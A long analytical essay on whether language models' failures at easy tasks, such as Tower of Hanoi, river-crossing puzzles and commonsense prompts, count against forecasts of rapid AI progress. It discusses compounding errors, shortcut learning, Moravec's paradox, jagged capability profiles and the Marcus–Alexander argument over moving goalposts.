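Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, dropping towers of more than twelve disks and crossings with six or more pairs, but defended the rest. They pointed out that accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi starts to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the answer easily fits, and that the first wrong move with eight disks comes at around move 40 of 255. In River Crossing, the models were already failing with three pairs. These are good replies. A shortage of space can't explain the failures at eight disks, although the early mistakes prove less for ten, because a model that listed moves without working them out would also go wrong early.

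Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks, instead of the solution itself. Several models nearly always wrote a correct program, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give precise rates. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are standard and probably in the training data. That is likely, so the programs may show only that the models remember the method. But remembering the method is a different ability from carrying it out for 255 moves without a mistake, so failing to carry it out isn't evidence that a model doesn't remember it.

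### Small errors over many moves

A sudden collapse in accuracy does not necessarily mean that a model has stopped reasoning. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing *m* moves without a mistake is *p*^*m*. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that 99.99% accuracy per move gives only a 44% chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with thirteen disks. The table extends this calculation to other cases.

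| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | practically 0 | 0.03% | 44% |

Each column drops steeply, although the model is equally good at every move. Part of the apparent cliff comes from plotting results against the number of disks, because the number of moves grows exponentially as disks are added.

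But this can't be the full explanation. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so the chance of solving eight should be roughly the square of the chance of solving seven. Claude's accuracy was a little under 80% with seven disks, so it should have been about 60% with eight, but it was close to zero.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit their data badly. They suggest that a model's small inaccuracies in weighing earlier tokens build up together over a long text, until the total crosses a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy *a* on a task of length *c* has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of plausible ways to go wrong, *q*. When *q* is 2, it reduces to

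$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

Because the length is squared, accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then drops quickly. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight kinds of repetitive task, using three models and about 200,000 prompts. It usually fitted very well, but it was systematically off in some cases and failed completely in one. For a model that solves 80% of seven-disk puzzles, the version above predicts 33% with eight disks, which is closer to the truth but still not zero.

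On this account, a model with less noise gets further before it fails, and there is no fixed length at which reasoning stops working. Gemini 2.5 Pro did get much further than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the account is right, better models can reach greater lengths before they collapse, as someone who believes in the trend would expect.

### Later tests of the same puzzles

Long answers don't seem to be the whole problem, because a model can still fail when it answers in pieces. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves at a time, starting from the current position. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies working together in a dialogue did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

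In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had models make one move at a time, while a program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models failed on smaller towers than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they too went round in loops. Each result comes from a single run on models that are now old, but the two studies together are good evidence that the failures of 2025 were not caused just by running out of space.

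In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only crossings that have a solution. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. So the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty, and low scores on crossings with more pairs were weak evidence of a limit on reasoning.

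Then in November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asks a language model for one move, giving it only the information it needs for that move. It asks repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of any other, makes that move, and starts afresh. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right move wins with probability

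$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With *p* at 99% and a required lead of four votes, the wrong move wins about once in 100 million moves, so the system has a 99% chance of getting through all the million-odd moves. Without voting, it would have almost no chance. Small models that don't write out reasoning steps were good enough for this.

People had designed the procedure and divided up the puzzle, so this success doesn't show that a model could have solved it by itself. But it narrows down what was missing. The models could find individual moves but couldn't stay accurate over hundreds of moves that depend on one another. This is a much smaller gap than an inability to reason. It still matters for forecasts because people expect AI systems to take on longer and longer tasks, though most real tasks offer chances to notice and fix a mistake.

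More recent models have improved on other puzzles of this sort. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 each attempted 200 puzzles from each of three sets and solved none of the 600. In October, GPT-6 Astra tried 50 from each set and solved 68% of the extreme sudokus, 26% of the hard mazes and all of the third set, Snowflake. The samples were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to infer a permanent barrier from a score of zero, even a well-measured one. Six of Astra's 16 failed sudokus ended in an error at the company providing access to the model rather than in a wrong answer.

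Bubeck, who works for OpenAI, says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) that the failures on Apple's own puzzles came from a quirk in how companies trained models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The article gives no test results to support this.

### Whether a general intelligence should manage eight disks

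Marcus called the Apple paper "pretty devastating" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, but he also pointed out its main weakness, that many people make mistakes with eight disks too. This comes close to giving up step 2, because if people who can reason fail the puzzle, failing it doesn't show that a system can't reason.

Marcus replied that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer, not merely copy people, and that we wouldn't accept a system that failed to carry the one just because people sometimes do. This is a reasonable standard for what to build, and a 2025 model that failed with eight disks didn't meet it. But failing to meet it doesn't show that the model lacks an ability people have. Like Chollet's definition, the standard also doesn't refute claims about the trend.

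The standard may also be easier to meet than Marcus implied, because a model can write a program and run it. Khan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini, working without tools, repeatedly labelled solvable crossings impossible, including one with five pairs and a boat for three. When it could run Python code, it solved that crossing and one with twenty pairs and a boat for four. (The smaller puzzle is the better evidence, since Gemini easily solved crossings with the larger boat.) Shojaee and colleagues answer that this is like letting a student use software in an integration exam meant to test the student's understanding. Marcus adds that models don't always write correct code.

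Who is right depends on the claim. If the claim is that a language model can reliably carry out an algorithm without tools, letting it use Python doesn't test the claim. But a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do for a company in 2028 is about systems that can use tools like Python, so a failure without them doesn't refute it.

Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author on the Apple paper, told Marcus that he and his colleagues were arguing not only that models have limits but also that, judging by the "thoughts" the models write down, "their process is not logical and intelligent". The strongest evidence for this is that the models did no better when given the method, but an accumulation of small errors could explain that result equally well.

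### Failures as evidence about the human mind

Strange failures are better evidence on another question, which is whether the human mind works like a language model. If people understood language the way GPT-3 produced it, they should make the same sorts of mistakes. They mostly don't, which counts against the theory. The amount of training also counts against it. GPT-3 learned from roughly half a trillion words, which would take thousands of years to hear, while children talk fairly well after about three years.

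We can't infer from any of this how capable language models will become. Aeroplanes are a poor guide to how birds fly because they don't flap their wings, but nobody could have worked out their top speed from that. Similarly, a language model could fail in ways people don't because it works differently from us, and still end up better than us at most things. A cognitive scientist and a forecaster can therefore reasonably disagree about how much the same absurd answer matters.

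Critics can link the two questions by arguing that if people avoid a mistake because they have a mechanism the machine lacks, engineers may have to add that mechanism. But critics would need to show that no other mechanism can prevent the mistake, which the failure alone can't show.

### Right answers from shortcuts

Some evidence for step 4 of the argument, that high scores come from something other than the ability they are supposed to measure, doesn't depend on trivial failures. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) collects much of it. On the science benchmark SciEval, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of publicly available physics questions and 26% of new ones generated by a program. In another study, ChatGPT changed 20% to 40% of its answers when researchers slightly reworded the questions. Fodor concludes that benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to general cognitive ability.

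The SciEval comparison is much stronger evidence against a score than a screenshot of one failure, because it shows how large the problem is. If the new questions were equally hard, 39 of GPT-4's 65 points came from familiarity with the questions. But Fodor's evidence all dates from early 2025 or before, and it mostly concerns tests that ask for a short answer. For instance, Fodor objected that a model might guess the numerical answers in a mathematics benchmark without reasoning correctly. That objection doesn't apply to a proof that a computer has checked line by line.

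Quanta Magazine reports similar doubts about newer systems. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, found that reasoning models solved some visual puzzles with "surface-level 'shortcuts'" instead of the general rule. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati hypothesizes that the models do something between reasoning and pattern matching, and that the intermediate text works like mumbling to jog one's memory.

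Given these results, we can't assume that a model's written reasoning describes how it reached its answer. This weakens arguments that cite the text as proof that the model reasons. It also weakens arguments that cite nonsense in the text as evidence that the model doesn't, including Mirzadeh's argument from what the models' "thoughts" look like.

Even if models rely on shortcuts, step 5 doesn't automatically follow. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method can't be general if it differs from the human one. A model that has memorized a table of sums will fail on new sums, but one that has learned a general way of adding won't, even if its method is unfamiliar. A forecast depends on how widely the method works, and researchers can measure that. Mitchell wants models to get the right answers for the right reasons so that people can trust them,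 but also gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures. Nobody knows exactly what associations it uses, but they seem to work.

Researchers can test whether a trend is illusory by giving successive models both the familiar questions and altered versions of them. If scores rise only on the familiar questions, the trend is illusory. In the reading test that Bowman re-examined, scores on the altered versions rose more than three times as much as the score on the original. Although the original test exaggerated how good the models were, it understated how fast they were improving.

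## Why failing an easy task says little about hard ones

People's abilities tend to be correlated, so a person's failure at one task is fairly good evidence about how they would do at quite different ones. Someone who saw nothing wrong with advice to walk to the car wash, for example, probably wouldn't be good at mathematics. Doubting a model's mathematical ability because it gave that advice assumes that its abilities are correlated in the same way. Researchers have measured how far this is true of AI systems.

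### Why the inference works for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to measure different things. Psychologists have found the same pattern many times since. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single underlying factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores.

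Psychologists still disagree about why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Spearman attributed the correlation to a general factor, which he thought was a kind of mental energy. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes another view, that scores correlate because any two tests share some basic mental processes. If this view is right, a machine that solves the same tests by different processes might show different correlations.

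People also roughly agree about which questions are easy. Test designers often assume this when they use the Rasch model, a formula for the chance that someone with ability *θ* correctly answers a question of difficulty *β*:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be a strong student (*θ* = 3) or a weak one (*θ* = 0). On a hard question (*β* = 3), the strong student has a 50% chance and the weak one about 5%, so the stranger's chance is 27%. On an easy question (*β* = −3), the weak student fails about 5% of the time and the strong one only 0.25%. If the stranger fails the easy question, the odds are 19 to 1 that the stranger is weak, and their chance of solving the hard question drops from 27% to 7%.

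Now suppose the stranger is a machine, and the question people find easy is as hard for machines as the hard one. A strong machine would fail it 50% of the time and a weak one 95%. A weak machine is then only 1.9 times as likely to fail as a strong one, so a failure lowers the chance of solving the hard question only from 27% to 20%. The inference therefore requires the question to be easy for machines, as well as abilities to be correlated. We usually assume a question is easy for machines because it is easy for us.

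### Correlations between benchmarks

The abilities of AI systems do correlate, at least on benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study of 591 models on 12 tests in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together exactly, and 0 means they have no such relation.) *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's figure was 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. These figures are higher than those usually found in people.

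But some of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Similarly, schoolchildren's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but you can't use shoe size to work out which of two ten-year-olds knows more words.

When Krakauer compared only models from the same period, the average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 0.43 for those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contained only four models, so this is at most a hint that abilities have become less correlated.

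The leading models also differ slightly from each other. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability. On the index for software engineering, it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

All these correlations are between overall benchmark scores. A model that scores 20% on an easy benchmark will probably do badly on a hard one, but a single wrong answer doesn't show that a model's score is low.

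### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard each question in six datasets was for AI by fitting a Rasch model to the answers of more than 4,000 AI models per dataset. They compared these estimates with signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were close to zero. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for AI at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems, but at −0.08 on another.

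These measures are indirect, and an answer can be long without being hard, so the measures may partly explain the mismatch. But on a set of school science questions, experts' difficulty ratings also correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. *AraLingBench* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings with models' results on questions about the Arabic language. The models' median accuracy was 58% on the easy questions, 50% on the medium ones and 54% on the hard ones.

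*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how people and models performed on puzzles about finding words that fit certain spelling rules. Human performance moderately predicted model performance overall, with some large exceptions. About 83% of people found "loll", but models missed it 98% of the time. Models also missed "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, although both words are clearly in their vocabulary.

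The best evidence that people and models find the same things hard comes from *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), which ranked seven types of sentence by how difficult they were for people and for models. The rankings for larger models tended to be closer to the human ranking, and the one for OpenAI's o4-mini correlated with it at 0.929. Each rank is an average over many sentences, so it hides differences between individual sentences of the same type.

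*The Shared Word* (2026) shows both the general pattern and an exception to it. On Dutch word puzzles, Aya Expanse 32B got 18% right when all three human judgments were wrong, and 47% when all three were right. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that the humans got wrong every time.

How hard a task is for people is some guide to how hard it will be for models, but it seems to be a better guide for broad types of task than for single questions, and most failures cited as counterexamples are single questions.

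### Moravec's paradox

The idea that the tasks that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for people is much older than language models. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

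*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers discovered that machines could do tasks people find hard yet fail at ones people find easy. By 1965, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as a college freshman. In the early 1970s, laboratories connected their computers to cameras and robot arms. The best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. In 1991, two computers at Carnegie Mellon University could play chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that found and moved ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

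Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. We don't notice how difficult these skills are because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we aren't very good at it, but we had nothing better to compare ourselves with until computers came along.

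Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. He also gave an example of failure, a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

But Moravec, whose name we attach to machines' failures at easy tasks, forecast rapid progress. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate it takes forty years to make up a factor of a million. He expected hardware to match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty years.

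### Narayanan's critique

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox is neither true nor useful. To test it, researchers would have to measure how hard each task in a defined set is for people and for AI, then plot the results. Narayanan says that nobody has done this, and that the answer would depend on the choice of tasks.

AI researchers pay attention to tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, such as playing soccer, because these are good tests of progress. They also care about tasks that machines can do more easily than people, such as searching the web, because these are useful. They have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe or judging an image's brightness. They also tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts,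 because hardly anyone makes progress on them.

To see how much this matters, imagine 100 tasks divided evenly among the four groups.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 25 | 25 |
| Hard for people | 25 | 25 |

If the four counts are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is

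$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

With 25 tasks in every group, the correlation is zero, so knowing that a task is easy for people doesn't help predict whether it is easy for machines. If we drop the tasks that are easy for both and those that are hard for both, *a* and *d* become zero and the correlation becomes −1, because every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Even if researchers kept five of the 25 tasks in each neglected group, the correlation would be −0.67.

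News about AI is selective in much the same way. People share stories about a model proving a theorem or miscounting the letters in a word, but rarely about one adding two small numbers correctly or failing to predict the stock market. Someone who follows AI through such stories will get the impression of a paradox whether or not there is one.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired, such as STRIPS from the 1970s, worked in tiny worlds with fixed rules and broke down outside them. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which is supposedly hard for machines. So reasoning had been easy for machines only in closed domains such as chess. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, if it depends on everything that animal brains learned earlier.

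The critique's last point is that the paradox encourages predictions Narayanan considers alarmist. The idea that reasoning is easy for machines can lead people to expect superhuman scientists and chief executives soon. Chess programs improve by playing millions of games and learning immediately who won, but nobody can mark millions of legal arguments as quickly and accurately.

The paradox also gives people false comfort about robots by leading them to assume that progress must be slow. They assumed the same about computer vision until it improved dramatically around 2012. Narayanan advises people to stop relying on predictions of breakthroughs, since new technology usually spreads slowly enough for society to adapt. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and governments wasted much of the time since.

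The warning about robots looks good so far. In the autumn of 2026, as Kai Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recounts, an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge. It did so impressively after five iterations. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. (Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has an interest in the subject seeming urgent.)

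It is harder to say whether Narayanan was right that open-ended reasoning remained far from solved. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle the question, because work in mathematics can be checked automatically in a way that work in law can't.

Moravec's 1991 claim has a good defence. He said that "in an absolute sense" reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, and he supported this with estimates of the computation involved. He wasn't claiming a correlation across all possible tasks, so tic-tac-toe and hit songs have little bearing on his argument. If we want to know which human skills machines will acquire next, it is also reasonable to leave out tasks that no human can do. And robots did lag behind chess programs for decades. But this defence turns the paradox into a claim about two broad kinds of skill, and we can't use that claim to predict whether a particular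 task will still be hard next year.

Moravec and Narayanan disagree about whether the correlation between how hard tasks are for people and for machines is negative or zero. Either way, a critic who cites a failure can't assume that the task is easy for a machine because it is easy for people. The studies of single questions suggest a weak positive correlation, so failing an easy task is only weak evidence about harder ones.

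### The uneven profile of late 2026

People often call AI abilities "jagged", meaning that a system is strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find easier. The best models of late 2026 are a good example.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each turned a few weeks of research into a question with a checkable answer. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI described its history in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (QbitAI, 2026). When the test came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI, which runs it, wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By September 2026, after Epoch had corrected 12 problems and removed seven, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the remaining 43, failing about one.

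The same model did much worse on unsolved problems in mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave it 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each, and it solved two. It was also less impressive at operating ordinary software, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra and other models as controllers of a simulated humanoid robot on ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept any notes and code it had written, and then made ten scored attempts in new rooms.

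GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and these three tasks account for 30 of its successes. But no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack.

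Every model walked the robot to its goal every time, though Moravec expected mobility to be difficult, so the results don't divide neatly into success at thinking and failure at moving. The laundry result also doesn't show that language models can't handle cloth. According to QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF had recorded 143 valid attempts to unfold a T-shirt with a real two-armed robot, all unsuccessful, before GPT-6.2 Astra managed it. Its success rate over all 16 of XDOF's tasks was 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier.

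The test set-up can also cause some of the unevenness. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on a newer version of the ARC puzzles, depending on the software that connected it to the test. Someone who saw only the lower score might have thought these puzzles were a weak spot for the model.

Some of the unevenness in models' abilities probably comes from how they learn. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studied networks that learned a task which draws on a simpler skill. They learned the parts of the simpler skill that the task needed, while the rest became harder to detect inside them. Their average error on typical inputs was tiny, but on specially constructed inputs their probabilities were off by as much as 25 percentage points. This accounted for only some of the networks' failures, and the paper studied only one task. If large models learn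 similarly, one could be excellent at mathematics and still have gaps in skills we would expect any mathematician to have.

Failing an easy task therefore doesn't show that success on a hard one is fake. If someone suspects that a model took a shortcut, how it got the answer is far better evidence than whether it can do laundry. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem that AI solved, told QbitAI's readers that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

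Easy failures matter more when nobody can check the hard part. If a model gets a simple sum wrong in a long legal memo, a client who can't judge the law has some reason to trust the rest of the memo less.

Success at hard tasks doesn't show that a model is safe to use on easy ones either. An employer can assume that a mathematician can read a calendar, but should check whether a model that is good at mathematics can. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. It argues that how much people benefit from a model depends both on its average quality and on their finding out where it is unreliable. A model that always fails on tables of figures may be more useful than one that fails equally often at random, because people can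 learn not to give it tables.

### When the average matters and when the weakest step does

How much a model's weakness matters depends on how its tasks are connected. If a shop uses a model to translate 1,000 product descriptions and the model gets 95% of them right, someone has to fix about 50. A mistake in one description doesn't affect the others, so the average is what matters here.

In a chain of steps, such as the moves in the Tower of Hanoi, one mistake can make the whole task fail. If errors are independent and each step succeeds 95% of the time, all ten steps of a ten-step task will succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). That chance is lower if the average stays at 95% but some steps are less reliable than others.

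| Reliability of the ten steps | Average | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All at 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 50% | 95% | 50% |
| All at 90% | 90% | 35% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% |

For a given average reliability, a chain of steps is most likely to succeed when every step is equally reliable, so a model can have a high average score and still do poorly at work. Suppose a model improves from 90% to 100% on each of the first nine steps of a ten-step job but always fails the tenth. Its average rises from 81% to 90%, and it still never finishes the job. If the next model also completes the tenth step every time, the average rises by only ten percentage points, but the success rate for the whole job goes from zero to 100%.

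People can often work around a weak step by doing it themselves, or by checking the model's work and letting it try again. If someone catches every mistake and the model gets one more try at each step, per-step reliability rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance of finishing all ten steps rises from 60% to about 98%. This assumes the second try is independent of the first. Retrying won't help if the model fails the same step every time, as all the models did with the laundry.

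For some work, a model's best results matter much more than its average or its weakest step. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can try a model on 68 Erdős problems, discard the 66 failures and publish the other two. At $300 per problem, each solution would cost at most about $10,000, which is cheap for a problem that people had failed to solve.

A persistent failure at one easy task should therefore lower a forecast of average scores only slightly. If a job includes that task, though, the failure matters more to a forecast that AI will do the whole job unaided.

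## When a new counterexample moves the goalposts

When a model learns to do something critics said it couldn't, the critics often point to a new failure. People who expect rapid progress call this moving the goalposts. Sometimes it is, but a critic may also be using the new example to make the same point as before.

### What counts as moving the goalposts

Moving the goalposts means replacing a stated criterion with a harder one after somebody has met it, without admitting the change. Suppose a critic says that models will understand stories when they can summarize a novel. A model then does it, and the critic says that summaries are easy and that real understanding means writing a novel. The critic would not be moving the goalposts if they had said, "I thought summaries needed understanding, and I was wrong." They could still doubt that the model understands stories, but they would have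 openly admitted their mistake.

Critics move the goalposts only when they change a criterion they set themselves. If one critic says that models will never summarize a novel, and another, who never agreed with that claim, later says that models can't write one, neither has changed position. They can seem to have done so if readers treat them as a single group of "doubters".

Optimists can do the opposite, switching to an easier criterion when AI looks likely to miss the original one.

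One good reason to use a new test after a machine has passed the old one is that the old test turned out to measure the wrong thing. In 1979, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that an AI able to beat a grandmaster at chess would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it couldn't play checkers. Winning at chess was a poor test of general intelligence, so people were right to drop it.

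In his book, Hofstadter also repeated a remark by the computer scientist Larry Tesler that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The remark describes what is now called the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a problem a test of intelligence once a machine has solved it. This may be a bias in favour of humans, or people may be learning something about the problem. They did learn something from chess, because they could see that Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else. People who drop every test as soon as a machine passes it, without looking at how it passed, can't justify doing so in this way.

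The other good reason for citing a new counterexample is that the critic's claim was general from the start, and the new failure is another instance of it. If I say that a car's brakes are unreliable and a mechanic repairs the fault that made it skid on Monday, another skid on Tuesday supports my claim. But the new case has to be about as hard as the old one. A skid on ice at 90 miles an hour wouldn't show that the mechanic had failed.

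### How to check

Two questions help to separate these cases. The first is whether the critic stated the criterion before a system met it, which identifies criteria invented afterwards. The second is whether the critic has said what result would satisfy them, which identifies claims that no result could refute, such as "it will never *really* understand".

A critic who passes this check can still be wrong, as Hofstadter was about chess. If a critic fails it, we can't use their criterion to test their claim about AI, though the claim may still be true.

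Some critics also treat every failure as evidence that a model doesn't understand, and every success as no evidence either way. But the probabilities have to balance. If *U* is the hypothesis that the model understands, then

$$P(U) = P(\text{pass})\,P(U \mid \text{pass}) + P(\text{fail})\,P(U \mid \text{fail})$$

Our present confidence in *U* is an average of what it would be after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a failure would lower our confidence, a pass has to raise it.

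A failure and a pass can change our confidence by very different amounts. Suppose we are 30% confident that a model understands, and that it would pass a test 95% of the time if it did and 50% of the time if it didn't. A failure should then lower our confidence to 4%, while a pass should raise it to 45%. If the question is famous and probably in the training data, a model without understanding might pass 90% of the time, so a pass would raise our confidence only to 31%. A critic can therefore reasonably give little weight to a new model fixing a well-known mistake, but not to steady improvement by new models on unpublished questions.

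### The argument between Marcus and Alexander

In January 2020, GPT-2 miscounted trophies in one of nine prompts that Alexander later retested. It also wrote that someone who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole, and it advised people who drop anvils on their feet to "do these slowly". Marcus used these failures to argue against an idea associated with the philosopher John Locke, that a mind can learn everything from experience without much built-in structure. He thought that GPT-2 was a very good test of this idea and that the idea had failed.

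That August, Marcus and Davis wrote a similar article about GPT-3 for MIT Technology Review. In one of their prompts, someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

In June 2022, the later version of GPT-3 that got most of the original nine prompts right also scored 4.5 out of six on a sample of prompts from this second article, as marked by Alexander. One prompt described a dining table too wide for a doorway. The old version's solution was to saw the door in half, while the new version's was to take the legs off the table. The half mark was for a prompt in which a lawyer with stained trousers decides to wear a bathing suit to court. In the new version's answer, the lawyer still wore it to court, but the text added that this would normally be inappropriate.

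Alexander also reworded a couple of the failed prompts until the model got them right. Counting the reworded versions would have lowered the bar, but he based the scores on Marcus's wording.

In the same post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described what he saw as a cycle. Somebody releases an impressive AI. A critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that these tasks need true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then succeeds at them, and the critics find "other, slightly less trivial tasks" and make the same argument again.

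This amounts to an accusation of moving the goalposts. It is fair if Marcus claimed that models like GPT-2 would never be able to count trophies. Marcus replied the next day that this was not his claim, and that the real question was "the replicability of the general phenomena", not the particular strings of words he and Davis had tested. He said that their goalposts hadn't moved and were all in *Rebooting AI*, a 2019 book that went to press before they had heard of GPT-2. They had borrowed one of the prompts, a conversation about whether to buy Jack a top, from the AI researcher Eugene Charniak, who used it in 1972.

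I think this shows that Marcus stated his general criterion in advance, so most of the later examples were new instances of an old claim. His complaint that Alexander had retested only the failures was also fair.

It is less clear what would have satisfied Marcus in 2022. He granted that the chance of a right answer on any given example had risen, but said there had been "zero qualitative change". He then offered to bet Alexander that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find, within a day, "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

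Alexander turned the bet down because he expected them to succeed. If they tried 300 prompts in a day, they would find 60 failures in a model that failed 20% of the time and six in one that failed 2% of the time. Marcus could have won with either number, so the bet's outcome would not have shown whether GPT-4 was a small improvement or a tenfold one.

Alexander replied by pointing to the trend. He imagined a benchmark of every reasoning problem you might ask a person, on which GPT-2 gets 20% and GPT-3 gets 40%. Marcus accepted that each version was better than the last and hadn't named any kind of problem that later versions would never solve, so Alexander questioned why the improvement should stop before 100%. He was still uncertain, and said he was "close to 50-50" on whether simply enlarging such systems would produce the deeper abilities that Marcus thought they lacked.

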